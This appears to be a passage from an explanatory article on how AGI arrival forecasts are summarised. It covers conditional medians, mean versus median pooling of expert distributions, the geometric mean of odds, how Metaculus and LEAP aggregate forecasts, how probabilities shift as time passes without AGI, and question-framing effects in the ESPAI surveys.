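Multiplying the two medians gives only an approximation, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. For example, in a group of three panelists, the first might be certain that the panel will agree before 2100 but give only a 20% chance that it will do so by 2050. The second might give an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a 75% chance that it comes by 2050. The third might answer 40% and 50% to the same two questions. Their median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But their individual chances of agreement by 2050 are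 20%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 20%, half the product of the two medians.

How far the real figure is from 40% depends on how each panelist's two answers are related. If ranking the experts by how confident they are that AGI will arrive gives exactly the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it, the middle person is the same for both questions and multiplying the two medians gives the exact figure. That pattern seems more natural than the one in the example, though people can believe that AGI is certain but distant. The safe method is to multiply each panelist's own two answers before taking the median.

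### A fixed date with a changing chance

LEAP repeats some of its questions, such as one about AI's impact on society, so it may well publish a newer date to compare with 2050. Comparing the two will require the chance of arrival as well as the date. The table shows what a single forecaster would believe if she kept LEAP's three conditional dates and changed only her chance of agreement before 2100.

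| Chance before 2100 | Conditional median | Chance by 2050 | Median without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 | 50% | 2050 |
| 80% | 2050 | 40% | 2057 or 2058 |
| 60% | 2050 | 30% | in the 2070s |
| 40% | 2050 | 20% | none before 2100 |

A headline based on the second column would show no change between the first row and the last, but the restricted mean would show one. If we draw straight lines between the known points and count from 2026 to 2100, a forecaster at 80% expects about 37 years without agreed AGI, and one at 60% expects about 47.

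A conditional median can move earlier when a forecaster becomes more doubtful that AGI will ever arrive. The forecaster with seven possible years starts out sure that it will, and her median is 2035. If she then moves the 35% she had placed on 2050, 2060 and 2100 to "never", she gives AGI a 65% chance of ever arriving, and 35 of those 65 points fall by the end of 2030. Her conditional median is therefore 2030, five years earlier than before, although she hasn't moved any probability to an earlier date. Her median without the condition is still 2035.

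This could also happen in a survey if people who had expected AGI late in the century switched to answering "never". The conditional median could then move earlier, which would look like growing excitement about AI.

### Conditions with no stated probability

LEAP publishes the probability of its condition, so readers can estimate an unconditional date. Other surveys give no probability for their conditions. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption", and ESPAI uses the same wording for HLMI. An earlier survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, from 2011, which assumed that no global catastrophe would halt progress, had a median of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The dates from these surveys don't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

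Some conditions are much narrower. For one of its forecasts, Samotsvety wrote that much depended on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan. The group thought the forecasted outcome would be "roughly 20% more" likely without such a conflict, though it called this highly uncertain.

Grace and colleagues mention ESPAI's condition, which only the HLMI question includes, as one possible reason why the date for HLMI is so much earlier than the one for full automation of labor. Perhaps researchers think science may well break down, and they are told to ignore that possibility only when asked about HLMI.

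A rough check counts against the simplest version of this idea, in which a disruption to science would permanently prevent automation and nothing else separates the two questions. The chance of full automation of labor by 2051 is 20%, and the chance of HLMI is already over 50%, so the chance that science has avoided disruption by then would be at most 40%. By 2110 the figures are 50% and 80%, so that chance would be about 63%. The chance of having avoided a permanent disruption can't rise over time, so this can't be the whole explanation. A temporary disruption fits better, but researchers would have to think one more likely than not by the middle of the century.

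Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have instead assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 for an Automated Coder is a conditional median. Someone who agrees with him about the technology, but sees a 40% chance that governments or companies slow things down enough to prevent an Automated Coder before 2028, would give it only a 30% chance of arriving by that November. Her median would be later than his, and how much later would depend mostly on how long she expects the slowdown to last.

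## The median forecaster and the median of a combined forecast

A survey or forecasting platform may have to combine hundreds of distributions for AGI's arrival date into one. Averaging everyone's dates doesn't work if a few people answer "never", so most organizations either average people's probabilities or take the middle answer. Journalists tend to call both results "the median forecast", but the two methods can give different 50% dates.

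Suppose three forecasters give AGI a 90%, 45% and 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. The second and third forecasters' median dates are after 2040, so the median of the three dates is too. But the average of the three probabilities is 55%, so a forecast made by averaging them has a median before the end of 2040.

People use "the median forecast" for any of these:

- **The median of individual medians.** Put the forecasters' own 50% dates in order and take the middle one.
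- **The median date under mean pooling.** Average the forecasters' probabilities at each date to get one cumulative curve, and find where it crosses 50%. Statisticians call this kind of average a linear opinion pool.
- **The median date under median pooling.** Take the middle probability at each date to get one cumulative curve, and find where it crosses 50%.

In the example, the middle probability for 2040 is 45%, so the median-pooled curve crosses 50% after 2040. The median of the individual medians also falls after 2040, and the two dates are always the same when the number of forecasters is odd, as the proof below shows. In practice, the choice that matters is between the middle forecaster and the average.

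### Two of five forecasters change their minds

For example, in a hypothetical panel of five, forecasters A and B move their dates much earlier after some surprising news, and the other three keep theirs.

| Forecaster | Median date before | Median date after | Chance by 2030 before | Chance by 2030 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2035 | 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| B | 2040 | 2031 | 5% | 45% |
| C | 2050 | 2050 | 2% | 2% |
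| D | 2060 | 2060 | 1% | 1% |
| E | 2080 | 2080 | 0% | 0% |
| Middle value | 2050 | 2050 | 2% | 2% |
| Average probability | | | 3.6% | 20.6% |

The median of individual medians stays at 2050 and the median probability stays at 2%, while the average probability rises almost sixfold. A and B already had the two earliest dates, so moving them even earlier doesn't change which forecast is in the middle. In any panel, just under half of the members can move their forecasts any distance away from the median without changing it.

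To find the mean-pooled 50% date, we need more of each person's curve.

| Forecaster | By 2040 before | By 2040 after | By 2050 before | By 2050 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 85% | 80% | 92% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 70% | 88% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 20% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| E | 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Average | 34% | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| Middle value | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

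Before the update, the averaged curve reaches 50% in 2050. After it, the curve is at 44% by 2040 and 56% by 2050, so linear interpolation puts its 50% date in 2045. The organizers could report a five-year shift using mean pooling or no shift using median pooling.

The median of individual medians can also move more than the mean-pooled median. If only C changes her original answers, raising her probabilities to 48% by 2040 and 65% by 2050, her median becomes 2041. The median of individual medians then moves nine years earlier, from 2050 to 2041. The average probabilities rise only to 37.6% and 53%, so the mean-pooled median moves about two years earlier, to 2048. This happens because the median of individual medians depends on the forecasters near the middle, whereas every forecaster's change in probability affects the average in proportion to its size.

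### Combining at each date or at each probability

The pooling so far has combined probabilities at fixed dates. On a graph with time along the bottom, this means drawing a vertical line at, say, 2040 and combining the heights where it crosses the forecasters' curves. You can also draw a horizontal line at a probability, such as 50%, and combine the dates where it crosses the curves.

Averaging probabilities and averaging dates can give very different results. If one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain of 2050, averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of each year. Averaging their dates gives a 100% chance of 2040, which both consider impossible. In the panel of five, when A and B update, the average of the median dates moves from 2053 to 2050, while the date from the averaged probabilities moves from 2050 to 2045.

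For medians, the direction makes no difference if the panel has an odd number of members. Call the number of forecasters 2k + 1. Let F(t) be one forecaster's probability of AGI by date t, and let Q(p) be the first date by which her probability reaches p. If it never gets that high, Q(p) counts as later than every date. The two functions describe the same curve, so for each forecaster:

Q(p) ≤ t exactly when F(t) ≥ p

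The proof then takes three steps:

1. The middle one of the 2k + 1 dates Q(p) is no later than t exactly when at least k + 1 of those dates are no later than t.
2. By the rule above, this is the same as saying that at least k + 1 forecasters have F(t) ≥ p.
3. At least k + 1 of the 2k + 1 probabilities are p or higher exactly when the middle probability is p or higher.

So the middle date for probability p is no later than t exactly when the median-pooled curve has reached p by t. Because this holds for every p and t, both methods give the same curve. When p is 50%, the median of individual medians is therefore the median date under median pooling.

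With an even number of forecasters, the usual median is the average of the two middle values, and the proof no longer works. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 2030 and gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2045, while another has a median of 2060 and gives 20%. Their medians average to 2045, but their probabilities for 2045 average to 55%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% before then. In a survey of a thousand people, the two middle answers are usually so close that this hardly matters.

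Adamczewski relied on this property in his 2024 reanalysis of ESPAI. In a footnote, he said it was probably a theorem and asked readers for a proof or counterexample. Hora, Fransen, Hawkins and Susel had already shown in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions.

A median-pooled curve may not match any single forecaster's view, because different people can be in the middle at different dates. In the panel of five, C happens to be in the middle at every date, but in a large survey the median expert for 2050 and the median expert for 2100 may be two people who disagree widely.

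### The geometric mean of odds

Averaging probabilities has a weakness near 0% and 100%, where a large change in one forecaster's odds can barely move the average. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters who say 1% and 10%, which average to 5.5%. If the first forecaster instead says 0.1%, she thinks the event is a tenth as likely, but the average only falls to 5.05%.

One alternative is the geometric mean of odds. It has three steps:

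1. Convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111.
2. Multiply the odds of all n forecasters together and take the nth root.
3. Convert the resulting odds o back into a probability, o / (1 + o).

This gives about 3.2% for forecasts of 1% and 10%, and about 1.0% for forecasts of 0.1% and 10%. The second result is less than a third of the first, so the method is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%. That is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to, but a problem if she was overconfident.

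The method fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% gives odds of zero, which makes the combined forecast 0% whatever the others said. An answer of 100% gives infinite odds, which makes the combined forecast 100%. If one person answers 0% and another answers 100%, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined.

In the panel of five, E gives a 0% chance of AGI by 2030, so the geometric mean of odds is 0% both before and after A and B change their minds. You could replace E's answer with a very small number, but the result depends on which number you choose. With 0.1%, the combined probability rises from 1.6% to 4.4%, and with 0.01%, from 1.0% to 2.8%.

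This ruled out the method for ESPAI. For nearly every year that Adamczewski might have used, the curves fitted to many respondents' answers were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. This is partly because computers can store a number extremely close to zero but round a number equally close to one up to exactly one. Better programming could prevent that rounding, but many respondents had entered 0% or 100% themselves.

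Adamczewski experimented with winsorizing the forecasts. When he replaced everything below about 10% with 10%, and everything above about 90% with 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary average for both HLMI and FAOL. So averaging these researchers' probabilities is roughly like ignoring how far any answer goes beyond 10% or 90%. He found that quite extreme, since the survey itself asked half of the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

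### The 2023 survey under both rules

For his final comparison, Adamczewski kept mean pooling, which the survey's team had used, and median pooling. He drew both curves for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). In all six cases, the mean-pooled curve started higher and the median-pooled curve later overtook it. Median pooling therefore gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, which makes the researchers as a group look more certain about the timing.

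The raw answers about FAOL show where the early gap comes from. These are the answers, before any curve fitting, from respondents who were asked for probabilities.

| Years until FAOL | Average probability | Median probability | 15th to 85th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| 20 | 12.3% | 2% | 0% to 30% |
| 50 | 24.7% | 10% | 0% to 60% |

The researchers' mean probability of AGI within 20 years is six times their median. Most of them give it almost no chance, but a minority give it 30% or more. Because no one can answer below 0%, no low answers offset the high ones, which raise the mean but have little effect on the median.

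At much later dates, the effect reverses. By 2500, most of the fitted curves for FAOL are close to 100%, and the remaining low curves pull the average down. In between, for 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%, with far fewer in the middle. When opinion is that divided, a small change in the size of each cluster could move the median a long way. The HLMI answers follow the same pattern but are less lopsided and never form two clear clusters.

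Because the two curves cross somewhere in the middle, the 50% date can be nearly the same under both rules while the dates on either side of it are far apart, as they are here. Adamczewski notes that his method and the original one give very similar median years when he keeps HLMI and FAOL separate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore introduces little error by loosely calling 2047 a median estimate, though an equally loose label for a 20% date would introduce more.

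Adamczewski also objects to how earlier plots showed uncertainty. The 95% interval they drew around the averaged curve shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of researchers, and it is narrow because thousands of people answered. A casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion, but a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot. Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves instead, and he is most confident about this change.

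### Separating the pooling from the merging

Adamczewski's headline curve also differs from the published ones in merging the answers about HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast, giving the two questions equal weight. The table shows his figures and an estimate of the effect of merging alone.

| Answers included | Pooling rule | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
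| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, merged (estimate) | Mean | about 2037 | about 2080 | after 2110 |
| Both, merged | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The survey's team published 2116 for the 50% date for FAOL. Adamczewski's table has 2110.)

Median pooling does not account for the 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073, as the estimated row shows. With equal weights, a merged curve under mean pooling is the average of the HLMI and FAOL curves. By 2047 the HLMI curve is at 50% and the FAOL curve is below 20%, so their average is between 25% and 35% and must have passed 20% some years earlier. By 2110 the two curves are at 80% and 50%, an average of 65%, so the merged curve reaches 80% only after that. Linear interpolation between the known points puts the merged curve at 20% in 2037 and 50% in 2080. The 2080 date is probably a little late, because the real curves tend to flatten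 as they rise.

Merging the forecasts moves the 50% date by about three decades. Switching to median pooling afterwards moves it much less, and the estimate is too rough to show whether that shift is earlier or later. For the 20% date, merging adds about six years and median pooling adds about eleven more. For the 80% date, median pooling gives an earlier result, 2103 instead of some time after 2110.

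Adamczewski is moderately confident that merging HLMI and FAOL is an improvement. He treats them as two ways of asking the same question, which should in principle get the same answer. He also thinks that publishing two results lets people choose the one they like. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey's preprint, and seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Of these, six gave only the HLMI date, which is earlier, and one gave both.

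The merged date of 2073 falls between two answers that are more than sixty years apart, and few respondents may hold the view it describes. Adamczewski raises a version of this objection, that researchers may have no stable opinion to report if a change of wording moves their answers so far. He replies that the earlier analyses had already merged people who gave years with people who gave probabilities, and that those groups also differ systematically. Anyone who refuses to merge answers across wordings would have to separate those groups too.

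If the merged date moves from one survey to the next, readers also can't tell whether opinion changed about tasks, occupations, or both.

### Why the fitted curves matter less

The survey team had to fit curves before pooling because the raw answers aren't directly comparable. Some are dates and others are probabilities, and the probability questions covered 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI but 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. "The next 20 years" also ends in a different calendar year in each edition of the survey.

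The team chose the gamma curve that minimized the sum of squared differences between a person's probabilities and the curve's. This treats an error of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%. Adamczewski thinks this is the wrong measure, because moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of being wrong from 6% to 1%, which is a bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%.

For the respondent whose 90% became 99.98%, the odds grew by a factor of 777. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor in this sense. When he tried log loss, a measure of error that penalizes such mistakes heavily, the worst cases disappeared. He also tried several other families of curves, including one of his own that passes exactly through all three points.

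None of this changed the pooled curves much, and Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why. Most of the fits were acceptable to begin with. Part of the reason may also be that even a jump from 90% to 99.98% in one person's answer raises the average of a thousand people by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Choosing between the mean and the median

Adamczewski uses median pooling for his headline curve, but he has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. He chose it only because it gives the same curve in both directions, and he calls averaging the probabilities a reasonable option.

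For any given year, the averaged curve gives the chance that a date drawn at random from a randomly chosen respondent's distribution falls by that year. This is a natural summary of what the researchers believe if you have no idea which of them to trust, and it reflects the views of a minority who think AGI may come soon. In the panel of five, a policymaker who heard only that the median chance of AGI by 2030 was still 2% would not learn that two of her five advisers now put it at roughly 50%.

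Averages also add up. Imagine three forecasters dividing 100% between AGI before 2035, AGI from 2035 to 2060, and AGI later or never. The first gives 80%, 10% and 10%, the second gives 10%, 80% and 10%, and the third gives 10%, 10% and 80%. The average for each period is 33.3%, and the averages sum to 100%. The median for each period is 10%, so the medians sum to 30%. (A median-pooled cumulative curve avoids this particular problem, because it never falls, but its rise over a period generally isn't the median of what people said about that period.)

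However, an averaged curve is often too spread out. Forecasters may each have different evidence for the same conclusion. Sharing it would make them all more confident, but an average can't be more confident than the most confident forecaster. So even when every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, the average of their forecasts may not be.

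Hora and his co-authors describe averaging as the most widely used procedure and say it has both desirable and undesirable properties. According to *From the Editor*, the introduction to their paper's journal issue, they argue that the median works better. No one can check this for AGI, because comparing the rules' accuracy would take many resolved questions of the same kind, and AGI can arrive at most once.

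Accuracy is not the only consideration when describing a change in opinion. The average can reflect large changes by some people, while the median can show whether the middle of the group has moved. If the two shift differently, the spread of opinions has probably changed, which a single number would not show.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

The number at the top of a Metaculus question is called the Community Prediction. Metaculus describes it in its FAQ as based on the median of users' forecasts, weighted by recency. In an older post about its record on AI questions, Metaculus calls it a "time-weighted median".

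The site keeps each person's most recent forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to exp(√n), so newer forecasts count for more. On a question with 2,000 forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight, so about 3% of participants can visibly shift the combined forecast.

With unequal weights, the median is the value at which the running total of weight reaches half of the full weight. The proof above still works if you add up weights instead of counting people, unless the weights split exactly in half.

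For a yes-or-no question, "the median of user forecasts" is clear. For a date question, each user enters a distribution, so the phrase could mean either taking the median of users' probabilities at each date or mixing the distributions and taking the median of the result. The 50% date might be similar either way, but the 25% date could differ by years. Anyone comparing Metaculus' early dates with another source's needs to know which rule produced them.

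An example in the Metaculus FAQ shows that the Community Prediction can move when no one has changed their mind. The example omits recency weights for simplicity. Alex says 80%, Bailey says 60% and Cedar says 20%, so the Community Prediction is 60%. Bailey then withdraws her forecast, and the prediction falls to 50%, the midpoint of the remaining two.

Withdrawals like this can be automatic, because by default the site withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user updates or reaffirms it. For a question open for thirty years, that is three years. So a change in the Community Prediction on AGI could reflect new opinions, new participants or the departure of old ones, and readers can't tell which from the headline number.

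Until November 2024, Metaculus also maintained the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better track records and pushed the result away from the middle to correct for underconfidence. For questions that resolved in 2021, it was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with an average squared error (the Brier score, for which lower is better) of 0.107 compared with 0.108.

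### How LEAP combines forecasts

The LEAP panel reports medians for some results and averages for others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind its first three surveys, which had 339 expert participants. Most questions asked for 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The headline figure is the median of the experts' 50% answers, so "the median expert" in LEAP's reports means the expert whose 50% answer falls in the middle.

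The median forecaster is the middle person in a weighted panel. The team weights the answers so that the panel resembles the people invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a social movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees, and weighting reduced their share to 12%. Staff of top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees, and weighting raised their share to 16%. Murphy and colleagues report that the weights didn't substantially change any result.

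For questions that ask panelists to divide 100% between scenarios, LEAP reports averages so that the results still sum to 100%. One such question asked which of three descriptions would best match AI progress in 2030. Experts gave an average of 23% to the "rapid" scenario and 28% to the "slow" one. These percentages are averages while LEAP's headline figures are medians, even though the same people gave both sets of forecasts.

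The team also builds a pooled distribution for each question with quantile answers. They fit a smooth curve to each expert's three quantiles, then mix the curves according to the weights (mean pooling). The three quantiles don't determine the curve's shape below 25% or above 75%, so the team warns that the results might be less reliable there. For AGI, that would include much of the early tail.

The two rules can be compared on LEAP's question about what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030.

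| Summary of the experts' forecasts | 25% quantile | 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the individual quantiles | 9% | 28% |
| Pooled distribution | 7.3% | 34.6% |

Horizontal median pooling takes the median of everyone's 25% quantiles and the median of everyone's 75% quantiles. It gives a range 19 percentage points wide, while mean pooling gives one of about 27. The extra width comes from disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues split the variance of each pooled distribution into the average uncertainty within individual forecasts and the differences between forecasters. Across all the questions with quantile answers, the first accounted for 49% of the variance and the second for 51%.

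The team pools the forecasts to show the full range of expert belief and doesn't claim that the pooled distribution is the best forecast. A footnote cites research showing that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated result.

If LEAP's 2026 dates for AGI follow the panel's usual practice, each is the median of the dates the experts gave for that probability. A pooled distribution of the same answers would probably start earlier and end later, as it does for the question about work. Comparing LEAP's 25% date, 2039, with a 25% date from ESPAI's averaged curve would then mix two pooling rules, as well as two definitions of AGI.

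## The probability of AGI before a near-term date

Someone who thinks AGI may never arrive can still give a probability by a date, such as "a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2030", and very late possible arrival dates can't distort that probability.

The probability of AGI by a given date doesn't show how the forecast is distributed on either side of that date. The forecaster with seven possible years gives AGI a 35% chance by the end of 2030. If she moved the remaining 65% from later years to "never", her answer for 2030 would still be 35%, even though she would have gone from being certain of AGI to thinking that it probably won't happen.

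The probabilities that a single forecast gives for two different dates can also move in opposite directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the author lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within a few years because of the progress made in 2025, but he saw a reasonable case that the same progress should raise the probability of full automation by 2033. A reader who saw only the near-term probability would think he had become more sceptical overall.

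The phrase "by 2030" is also ambiguous, because some people mean before 2030 begins and others mean before it ends. This is a smaller problem, but it grows as the date approaches. At the end of 2026, the two dates are three and four years away. A forecaster whose lognormal distribution has a median of 20 years and a log standard deviation of 1 gives AGI a 2.9% chance within three years and a 5.4% chance within four.

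### From a shift in the median to a probability

If a forecaster's whole curve moves earlier, her median date and her probability by 2030 both change, and a short calculation links them. Let F(t) be the height of her old curve at date t. If every date moves d years earlier, the new curve has the height at t that the old one had d years later, so:

rise in probability by t = F(t + d) − F(t) ≈ d × (yearly probability near t)

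The approximation holds as long as the yearly probability doesn't change much over those d years. A forecaster who gives each year around 2030 a 0.5% chance adds about 5 percentage points by moving her curve ten years earlier. Someone who gives each of those years 4% adds the same amount by moving their curve 15 months earlier.

Scott Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2034, an average rise of 3.6 percentage points a year between those dates. Shifting the whole forecast two years earlier would add about seven points to his chance by 2030, but it would also move his 25% date to 2025, which has passed without AGI. Forecasters who already put a lot of probability on the next few years can't move every date earlier by the same amount, so an update has to move later dates more than near ones.

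The slope of the curve may also change at the date itself. A commenter on *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post sceptical of fast AI progress, expects companies to reach a limit on how much they can increase spending around 2030. After that, computing power would grow only as fast as chips improve, so he puts more probability on each year before 2030 than on each year after. If the figures were 4% and 2%, moving the curve a year earlier would add two points to the chance of AGI by 2030, and moving it a year later would subtract four. But good news about AI wouldn't necessarily change when companies reach the spending limit, so there is no reason to expect the bend to move with the rest of the curve.

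### The same date with different medians and spreads

The lognormal curve avoids the problem of moving probability into the past, because halving its median halves every waiting time. If M is the median in years and s is the log spread, the chance of AGI within t years is:

Φ((ln t − ln M) / s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations from its mean. With M = 20, s = 1 and a date four years away, the number in brackets is −1.61, and the chance of AGI by that date is 5.4%. The table gives the chance within four years for other forecasters.

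| Median wait | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.0002% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 20 years | 0.06% | 5.4% | 21% |
| 10 years | 3.3% | 18% | 32% |
| 5 years | 33% | 41% | 46% |

In the first column, the chance of AGI within four years stays below 0.1% even when the median halves from 40 years to 20. A forecaster with s = 0.5 and a median of 20 years puts 80% of her probability between about 10 and 38 years from now, and four years is well below that range.

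In the second row, raising s from 1 to 2 leaves the median at 20 years but raises the chance of AGI within four years from 5% to 21%. The increase comes from greater uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. A forecaster with s = 2 has an 80% interval from 18 months to about 260 years.

A forecaster with s = 1 would need a median of nine years to reach the same 21%. So a forecaster who goes from 5% to 21% may have cut her median by more than half, or she may have kept the same median but become less certain of it. You need a second point on her curve to tell which.

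More uncertainty lowers the probability of AGI by a given date, rather than raising it, when the median falls before that date. With a median of three years, the chance of AGI within four years is 72% if s is 0.5 and 56% if s is 2. If some people in a group expect AGI before 2030 and others expect it much later, a general loss of confidence would push their probabilities for 2030 closer together.

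Real forecasts don't have to follow a lognormal curve. Someone with a narrow spread around 20 years could still assign a 3% probability to a sudden breakthrough in the next four, which would hardly affect her median. The table shows how the median and the probability of AGI by an early date can diverge, but readers can't use it to infer a particular person's early probability from her median.

### Time passing without AGI

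A probability by a fixed date also changes when nothing happens. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance by the end of that year and a 25% chance by the end of 2030. If 2026 ends without AGI, she can rule out the first 5%. The other 95% is now all the probability there is, and 20 points of it fall before the end of 2030, so her new figure is 20/95, or 21%. In general, if "now" is the date she has reached:

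chance by t, given no AGI so far = (F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

Her median also moves. Half of the remaining 95% is 47.5%, so the new median is the date at which her original curve reached 52.5%. If the curve was rising by two percentage points a year around that date, her median is now 15 months later. She hasn't changed her model or learned anything about AI except that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

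If she had spread the remaining 20 points evenly over 2027 to 2030, her forecasts would develop like this:

| Date of forecast | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 25% | 5% |
| End of 2026 | 21% | 5.3% |
| End of 2027 | 17% | 5.6% |
| End of 2028 | 12% | 5.9% |
| End of 2029 | 6% | 6.3% |

The chance of AGI by 2030 falls by three quarters, while the chance of AGI in the coming year goes up. Many people find this combination odd. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explain it with the example of a tourist who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. She knows that 60% of the city's routes are still running, and that a running bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute periods before midnight. If no bus has come by 11:55, the chance that one will come before midnight has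 dropped from 60% to 20%, but the chance that one will come in the next five minutes has doubled from 10% to 20%.

In one of Falk and colleagues' examples, a geneticist is waiting for a call that his dean might make between 10 and 11 a.m. As the hour passed without a call, he became less confident that the dean would call at all, but more nervous about anesthetizing each new bottle of flies, which would wake up and escape if the phone interrupted him. Falk and colleagues show that both feelings were correct.

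The chance of AGI in the next year can also fall. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, treats AGI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. His method generalizes Laplace's rule, under which the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2). This chance falls from 1 in 12 after ten failures to 1 in 22 after twenty, because each failure suggests that the problem is harder. Davidson's versions also include an estimate of how likely the first trial was to succeed.

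Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that it hadn't arrived when he made the forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* shows how to calculate this by multiplying the chances of no AGI in each year from 2022 to 2036, each assuming no AGI before then, and subtracting the result from 100%. The average is a little over half a percent a year. Every year without AGI removes one of the 15 factors, so the chance by 2036 falls. The tourist's chance also falls with waiting, even though the tourist comes to see the next trial as more promising while Davidson sees it as less so.

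Some published forecasts assigned probability to dates that have since passed without AGI. Atkinson, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, combined a set of individual forecasts and got a 10% chance of AGI by 2024, 28% by 2030, 50% by 2043 and 59% by 2050. Since 2024 ended without AGI, the same curve now implies at most a 20% chance by 2030 (18 points out of the remaining 90). Its median moves from 2043 to around 2047, when the original curve reached 55%. The original 28% and 2043 are therefore outdated as a baseline for a new survey, even if forecasters' views have not otherwise changed.

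Alexander's forecast will change more if 2027 ends without AGI. His probability of AGI by 2034 would drop from 50% to 33%, because only 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points fall before then. His median would move to the date when his original curve reached 62.5%, which is around 2040 if the curve is a straight line between his 2034 and 2045 dates. This delay of five or six years would look like a big change of mind, but it would follow from numbers he has already published.

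The effect on a series that tracks "AGI by 2030" gets stronger each year. The invented forecaster should drop to 12% by the end of 2028 if she learns nothing else. If she still says 25% then, she has come to think near-term AGI is much more likely, even though a chart of her answers would be flat. Even a gentle downward slope may therefore hide a shift towards earlier dates. If she instead reported her chance of AGI within the next four years, her answer would have been 20% at the start of 2026 and 21% at the end of that year.

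A steady fall in this probability does not show that the sceptics were right. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* compares it to travelling towards a possible waterfall. With every mile that passes without one, you should think it less likely that a waterfall lies ahead. If there is one at the very end, you will have updated in the wrong direction the whole way, even though each update was reasonable.

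A year without AGI also brings new models, test results and research, which can outweigh the effect of the elapsed time. The AI Futures Project's medians moved earlier during 2026, even though AGI could have arrived that year. The formula gives the forecast to expect from someone who learned only that the year had passed without AGI, and any remaining change comes from other information.

### Asking for a probability or for a year

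ESPAI's forecasts depend heavily on whether researchers are asked for a probability or a number of years. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, the answers of researchers who gave probabilities for set numbers of years implied a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years, compared with 17 years for those who gave numbers of years for set probabilities.

The raw answers to the HLMI question show how this changes near-term probabilities. The last column of the table contains values interpolated between the median numbers of years the second group gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI.

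| Years after the survey | Median answer when asked for a probability | Probability implied by the median answers in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 25% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | about 80% |

Each column gives the median answer from a randomly chosen half of the respondents, so a real difference of opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. At ten years, how the question is asked changes the answer by a factor of about two and a half.

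The gap also appears in forecasts of when retail sales work will be automated. Adamczewski found that respondents asked for the probability of this happening by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% gave a year before 2043.

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes the same pattern in the 2016 survey and in trials with workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Both groups gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities rather than dates. AI Impacts had not seen the bias outside questions about AI and did not know which way of asking gives more reliable answers. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave the two halves equal weight.

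Equal weighting gives a combined wait of 24 years in the 2023 survey, down from 37 in the 2022 survey. If the team had asked only for probabilities in 2023, the wait would have been 34 years, a drop of three. If they had asked only for years, the drop would have been 20. The two rounds are comparable because both used the same mixture of questions. If a poll asks only for "the chance of AGI by 2030", a difference between its results and ESPAI's could come from the question format.

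*Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life* cites a 2013 study by Payne and colleagues in which people's estimates of their life expectancy were 8.6 years shorter, on average, when they were asked about dying by a certain age instead of living to it. This effect is related to that of asking for a year instead of a probability, but it comes from describing the same event in two opposite ways. It suggests that forecasters' answers about the chance of AGI by 2030 might not match their answers about the chance of reaching 2030 without it.

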